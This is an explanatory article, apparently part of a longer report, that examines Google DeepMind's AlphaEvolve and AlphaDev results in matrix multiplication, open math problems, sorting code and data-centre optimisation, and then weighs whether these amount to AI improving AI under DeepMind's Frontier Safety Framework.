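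| Information in the prompt | Earlier programs | Also scores, instructions and relevant literature |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

A user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change. The system picks one version from its database to improve and others as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores. A model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. The model was either Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is faster, or Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is stronger. The evaluator tests the edited program on easy cases first and drops it if it does badly, which saves time on the harder ones. The database keeps the programs with the best scores as well as programs that are good in different ways.

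Davis found the fall from millions of samples to thousands remarkable and wanted to know what had caused it. He also pointed out that AlphaEvolve has many optional settings, and that nobody outside Google could tell how much experimenting the published results had taken.

AlphaEvolve can also search indirectly, by evolving a program that looks for the answer. For matrix multiplication, the team gave it a standard numerical search program. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve added a penalty for values far from multiples of one half, and random noise to help the search escape poor solutions. The evaluator rounded the values the program found, so any method that passed was exact. This search improved the records for 14 matrix sizes, including 4×4.

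### 48 multiplications instead of 49

AlphaEvolve's method multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method uses. Google DeepMind called it the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. The saving is 2 percent, but it compounds when the entries are blocks and the method is reapplied to them. Splitting a 1,024×1,024 matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, then splitting each block the same way, reduces it to single numbers in five steps. Multiplying two such matrices therefore takes 48⁵, or about 255 million, scalar multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 282 million, a saving of about 10 percent.

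In 1970 Abraham Waksman had already published a method that uses even fewer multiplications, 46 for 4×4 matrices, but it works only if the entries commute, meaning that xy = yx. The basic trick is to compute (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁), which equals a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + a₁a₂ + b₂b₁. If b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, the first two terms add up to a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, the sum needed for matrix multiplication. The other two terms each involve only one of the matrices, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. Numbers commute but matrices generally do not, so the trick fails when the entries are blocks, and the saving cannot be compounded by applying the method recursively to larger matrices. Google DeepMind's white paper mentions such methods in a footnote, without naming Waksman.

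AlphaEvolve's method also had a drawback, because it used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, and multiplying two of them takes three ordinary multiplications. Davis calculated that the method might need between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers, and he doubted that it had much practical value.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the need for complex numbers. Any such method has many equivalent forms, and they found a form of AlphaEvolve's that uses only fractions. It works in any arithmetic except those, like modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. They also note that a similar method using complex numbers had been announced earlier. This weakens the claim that AlphaEvolve's was first, but the earlier method has no equivalent form without complex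 numbers.

It is less clear whether the new method saves time, because the count of 48 excludes additions. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), the formula for the number of operations in the first fraction-only version implies 230 additions and other simple steps for a 4×4 product, compared with 198 for using Strassen's original method twice. For 1,024×1,024 matrices divided down to single entries, the new method needs about 5 percent more operations in total, even though it uses 10 percent fewer multiplications. A program can avoid this by stopping while the blocks are still large, when additions take comparatively little time, but it then gets the 2 percent saving in multiplications only once or twice. The second paper's main result is a variant that accumulates smaller rounding errors.

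### More than 50 open problems

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in geometry, analysis, combinatorics and number theory. The goal in each was to find an object, such as an arrangement of shapes, that scores as well as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. For many of these problems, it evolved a series of search programs, each of which had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Early programs made large improvements to a crude starting object, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

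Some improvements were tiny. In a problem Paul Erdős posed about the overlap between two sets of numbers, the best bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Others were larger, such as a hexagon packing that reduced the outer hexagon's side length from 4.000 to 3.942.

The announcement highlighted the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, six coins fit around a seventh. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record. The record has since risen to 604, according to the current table in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024), which credits an AI model. The true maximum could be as high as 868.

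Davis thought the older work behind the 592 record was more interesting, because it came from a general study of symmetry that also improved the records in other dimensions. Cohn and Li's results support his point that one idea can achieve more than a search for a single arrangement. They changed an even number of minus signs to an odd number in a construction from 1967, which opened up space for more balls. This added between 256 and 2,048 balls to the records in dimensions 17 through 21, and the proof needed no computer.

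Davis also objected that Google DeepMind had published only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record. Without knowing the other problems, or how much time and computing power each one took, outsiders could not tell where the system was likely to fail.

### Later studies and other systems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a larger study by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Wagner and Terence Tao, followed in November 2025. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve was tested on 67 problems, where it rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. It also found the best arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

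Individual objects can matter more when they are part of a general proof. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes using AlphaEvolve to find structures that advance complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Combined with existing theory, these structures lead to statements about every possible algorithm. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, this work led to new results on how hard it is even to approximate the shortest tour of a set of cities.

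Other groups have obtained similar results without Google's system. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it also outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. These comparisons are between evolutionary systems, so they do not show how well a model would do with the same number of independent attempts. DeepMind's tests of FunSearch with parts removed one at a time indicate that each part helped. But a modern model needs far fewer samples than FunSearch's did, and the advantage of evolution may have changed too.

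In 2022 Kauers told Quanta Magazine that finding methods for multiplying small matrices is a search problem that suits computers, and that the real "game changer" would be for machine learning to produce a qualitatively new algorithmic idea. AlphaEvolve's mathematical records are mostly better examples of kinds of objects that people had already defined. General-purpose models have since gone further and proved major theorems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* credits an internal OpenAI model with proving that non-sofic groups exist and disproving Connes's rigidity conjecture, both long-standing questions about infinite groups.

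## AI that improves computing: AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve inside Google

Google DeepMind has also applied these methods to the software and chips that its own work depends on. In June 2023 it announced AlphaDev, which searched for faster ways to sort and hash data. In their post, Mankowitz and Michi argue that further gains must come from better code because chips are approaching their physical limits. They promise that new algorithms "will transform the foundations of computing".

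### One instruction fewer

AlphaDev plays its game by adding one assembly instruction at a time. Sorting programs mostly use three kinds of instruction. A move copies a number from one place to another, a compare records which of two numbers is larger, and a conditional move copies a number only if the last comparison had a particular result. One wrong instruction can break the program, so a player gets little guidance from programs that almost work. Mankowitz and colleagues trained AlphaDev for up to two days per task.

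The best earlier program for sorting three numbers, A, B and C, had 18 instructions. It used three moves to load the numbers, then three compare-and-swap steps, then three moves to store the results. The programmer Justine (2023) explains in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* that each compare-and-swap step takes four instructions: a move to make a spare copy, a compare and two conditional moves.

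The first step puts B and C in order, so that B is no larger than C. The second step finds min(A, C), the smaller of A and C. The third compares that number with B to find min(A, B, C). Since B is no larger than C, min(A, B, C) equals min(A, B).

This makes one of the moves unnecessary. Before the last comparison, the old program copied min(A, C) into the slot for the smallest number, in case it was smaller than B. But min(A, C) can be smaller than B only if it is A, and the slot already holds A. If the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, the slot already holds 1, so nothing needs to change. If they are 3, 1 and 2, min(A, C) is 2, which is larger than B, so the program overwrites the slot with 1 anyway. AlphaDev left out the copy and got the program down to 17 instructions.

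AlphaDev also reduced the program for sorting five numbers from 46 instructions to 42, but for four numbers it only matched the existing 28. It found another shortcut in a program for sorting eight numbers. Earlier steps in that program guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so min(A, C, D) can be replaced with min(A, C).

Reinforcement learning was not essential for the short programs. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a conventional random search, which makes small changes to a program and usually keeps those that help. The search failed to find the best programs from scratch, but when it started from a near-optimal program, it matched AlphaDev at sorting three, four and five numbers with less computation. AlphaDev kept its advantage on programs with branches, where the next instructions to run depend on a condition.

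OpenAI's language model GPT-4 also found the shortcut. Soon after the post appeared, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of the University of Wisconsin–Madison showed the model the original instructions, and it suggested deleting the same copy. Like the successful random search, GPT-4 started from a finished program, which is much easier to improve than to build from nothing.

### Why 70 percent became 1.7 percent

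Google DeepMind added AlphaDev's routines to libc++, the C++ library of the open-source LLVM project. They made sorting up to 70 percent faster for lists of five numbers, but only about 1.7 percent faster for lists of more than 250,000.

The deleted instruction can account for little of the 70 percent, because it was only one of 18. The library's old code used branches, which slow a processor down when it mispredicts them. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the gain to the removal of branches as well as to the new shortcut. Programmers already knew how to sort short lists without branches, and the 18-instruction program did so, so the 70 percent measures the improvement over the library's old code, not over the best human method. AlphaDev team member Gelmi (2022) submitted the change to LLVM more than a year before the post, under a title that mentioned only the absence of branches, *Introduce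 branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*.

The library sorts a long list by repeatedly splitting it into larger and smaller numbers, and it uses the short routines only on the small pieces that remain. Splitting takes most of the time. If the short routines take 4 percent of the total time, making them 1.7 times as fast reduces that to about 2.4 percent of the original total, and the whole job runs about 1.7 percent faster.

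Programs call these routines an estimated trillions of times a day, so even a 1.7 percent gain is useful, though it is far from transforming the foundations of computing. The gain also depends on the surrounding program. Removing the short-list routines made Justine's own sorting program 7 percent faster on a desktop computer. On the same computer, Google's earlier Vqsort library, which processes several numbers with each instruction, sorted more than four times as fast as either version of Justine's program.

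### AlphaDev's code after publication

*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) disputes the AlphaDev paper's claim that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. It presents a 14-instruction program that repeats some instructions in a loop, and a 15-instruction program that has no branches and looks up each number's final position in a small table. The loop can read the same memory location several times, which AlphaDev's rules did not allow. The limit of 17 may therefore hold under those rules, but the AlphaDev paper stated it without that restriction.

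Neri also wrote a version in ordinary C, which he called straightforward and probably not new. In six tests with different compilers and processors, it ran between 1.06 and 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's program. Recent compilers turned it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, so a shorter program isn't always faster, even without branches. Neri tested AlphaDev's assembly program, but the library contains a C++ translation, so his result doesn't show that the library's routine is slow.

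The shortcut was still in LLVM's source code in May 2026. The routine for three numbers uses it once, the routine for five uses it three times, and the routine for four uses only ordinary compare-and-swap steps. LLVM uses these routines only to sort simple numeric data into ascending or descending order. The surrounding code has changed since 2023. Programmers had withdrawn one revision because it slowed down sorting on small inputs, but LLVM's *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* restored it in October 2024 because it also fixed a slowdown on larger ones.

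### From sorting to data centres

Five days after the AlphaDev post, Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) presented the sorting work as part of a larger programme. It repeated the 70 percent figure but left out the words "up to". MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, had cut the amount of data in YouTube videos by 4 percent. Another system had won a circuit design contest with the best solution to 82 percent of the problems. The stated aim was to build general-purpose tools that could "optimize the global computing ecosystem", though the post added, "We're not there yet".

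The overview also described trials with Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. In these trials, AlphaZero reduced the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19 percent. Google instead deployed a short formula that AlphaEvolve wrote. According to Google DeepMind's white paper, the formula performed better than a reinforcement learning system, and engineers could read it and predict its behaviour.

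Borg wastes capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has processors free, or the reverse. For each machine that could take a job, the formula uses c, the share of the machine's free processors that the job needs, and m, the share of its free memory. The score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m), and higher is better. A machine where the job would take half of each scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A machine where it would take a tenth of the free processors but half of the free memory scores −(0.1 + 0.5 + 5 + 0.2) = −5.8. The first machine scores higher because the job would use both resources evenly. If two machines are equally balanced, the one with more room scores higher.

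The team developed the formula in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and used it in all of Google's data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. The 19 percent from the AlphaZero trials was a share of the underused hardware only, so the two figures are not comparable. If 5 percent of all hardware were underused, a 19 percent reduction would recover just under 1 percent of the total.

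AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip's memory and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a heuristic for choosing the size, which made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. This took days of automated experiments. Engineers would have needed several months according to the white paper, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's post.

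The chip result was smaller than the announcement implied. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU. The white paper says that the standard design software had independently found the same improvement at a later stage, but the announcement omits this. When Vuskovic and Nawalgaria offered AlphaEvolve to businesses, they wrote that it had accelerated the design of the next TPUs by "discovering more efficient arithmetic circuits".

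A year later, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, said one of its circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google had built it into the next generation of TPUs. The post gives no figure for the circuit's savings. AlphaEvolve also reduced write amplification in Spanner, Google's database, by 20 percent. Write amplification is the amount of data a system writes to storage for each unit it is asked to save, so a database that used to write 10 gigabytes to save one would now write eight.

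Commercial customers also reported gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest AI models. FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4 percent and saved more than 15,000 kilometres a year, which suggests the original routes totalled only about 144,000.

Outsiders can test the code that Google released, but few of the gains inside the company.

| Post | Reported gain | What outsiders can check |
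|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sorting up to 70 percent faster for five numbers, 1.7 percent for long lists | Code and speed |
| 2023 | Hashing 30 percent faster for inputs of 9–16 bytes | Code and speed |
| 2023 | Up to 19 percent less underused hardware in Borg trials | Neither the method nor the result |
| 2025 | 0.7 percent of computing resources recovered | The formula, but not the saving |
| 2025 | Kernel 23 percent faster, Gemini training 1 percent shorter | Neither the code nor the timings |
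| 2025 | Simpler TPU circuit | Neither the circuit nor its effect |
| 2026 | Spanner's write amplification down 20 percent | Neither the code nor the measurements |
| 2026 | Klarna's training speed doubled | Only Klarna can confirm it |

### AI improving AI, or ordinary optimisation?

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so by speeding up Gemini's training it helps produce its own successor. The published numbers give an idea of how strong this loop is. If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by about 19 percent. For that to cut total training time by 1 percent, the kernel must have accounted for about 5 percent of the total, so even eliminating its running time would have saved only about 5 percent.

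Halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of 1 percent, because 0.99⁶⁹ is roughly 0.5. At one cut a month, that would take almost six years.

Still, this is arguably an early form of AI improving AI. Better Gemini models make AlphaEvolve more effective, and AlphaEvolve frees engineers to work on other parts of the next model. The white paper also proposes training future models on AlphaEvolve's results, which could make them more capable as well as cheaper to train. Larger gains are also possible, at least where engineers have done less tuning. Klarna doubled its training speed, which is equivalent to all 69 cuts combined.

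These gains can be seen as ordinary optimisation. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, without any runaway effect. Each saving happens once, and the most wasteful code tends to get fixed first. People still choose what to improve and write the evaluator. The white paper calls the gains "moderate" and says the feedback loop for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

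The disagreement is about whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A 1 percent saving in training time is not evidence that it does, and judging by the published figures, this looks like ordinary optimisation. The engineering time saved may matter more, but Google DeepMind has not measured how much sooner that saving led to a better model.

### Where Google DeepMind discusses the risk

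In the 2022 AlphaCode paper, Li and colleagues included this loop among the risks, warning that coding ability could lead to systems that repeatedly write and improve themselves and so advance very quickly. The AlphaDev post, the 2023 overview and both AlphaEvolve posts do not discuss that risk. The 2026 post mentions safety only in a list of things AlphaEvolve has helped improve.

Google DeepMind does discuss it in separate safety posts on the same blog. Three months before announcing AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly high security for models that could do advanced machine learning research. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models. This is relevant to systems like AlphaEvolve, which Google used internally for more than a year before announcing it.

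Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two thresholds for AI that contributes to AI research. The company reaches the acceleration threshold when its use of AI makes progress substantially faster than before. A model reaches the automation threshold when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The main concern is that someone could steal such a model and use it to build much more powerful ones. The framework therefore recommends stronger protection against theft, and safety reviews before both high-risk internal use and public release.

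AlphaEvolve fits the framework's prediction that acceleration will come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Savings of about 1 percent fall well short of a substantial acceleration, although the framework gives no number for the threshold. To judge whether it is near either threshold, Google DeepMind may use tests of its models and data on how much AI has sped up its own research.

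Google DeepMind also publishes safety reports for individual models. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine learning research as one of the four areas where severe risks are most likely to arise. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent safety testing and the monitoring of the model's behaviour.

An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest framework an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. This is especially relevant to the acceleration threshold, because the evidence on whether it has been reached would include internal figures like AlphaEvolve's, which nobody outside Google can check.
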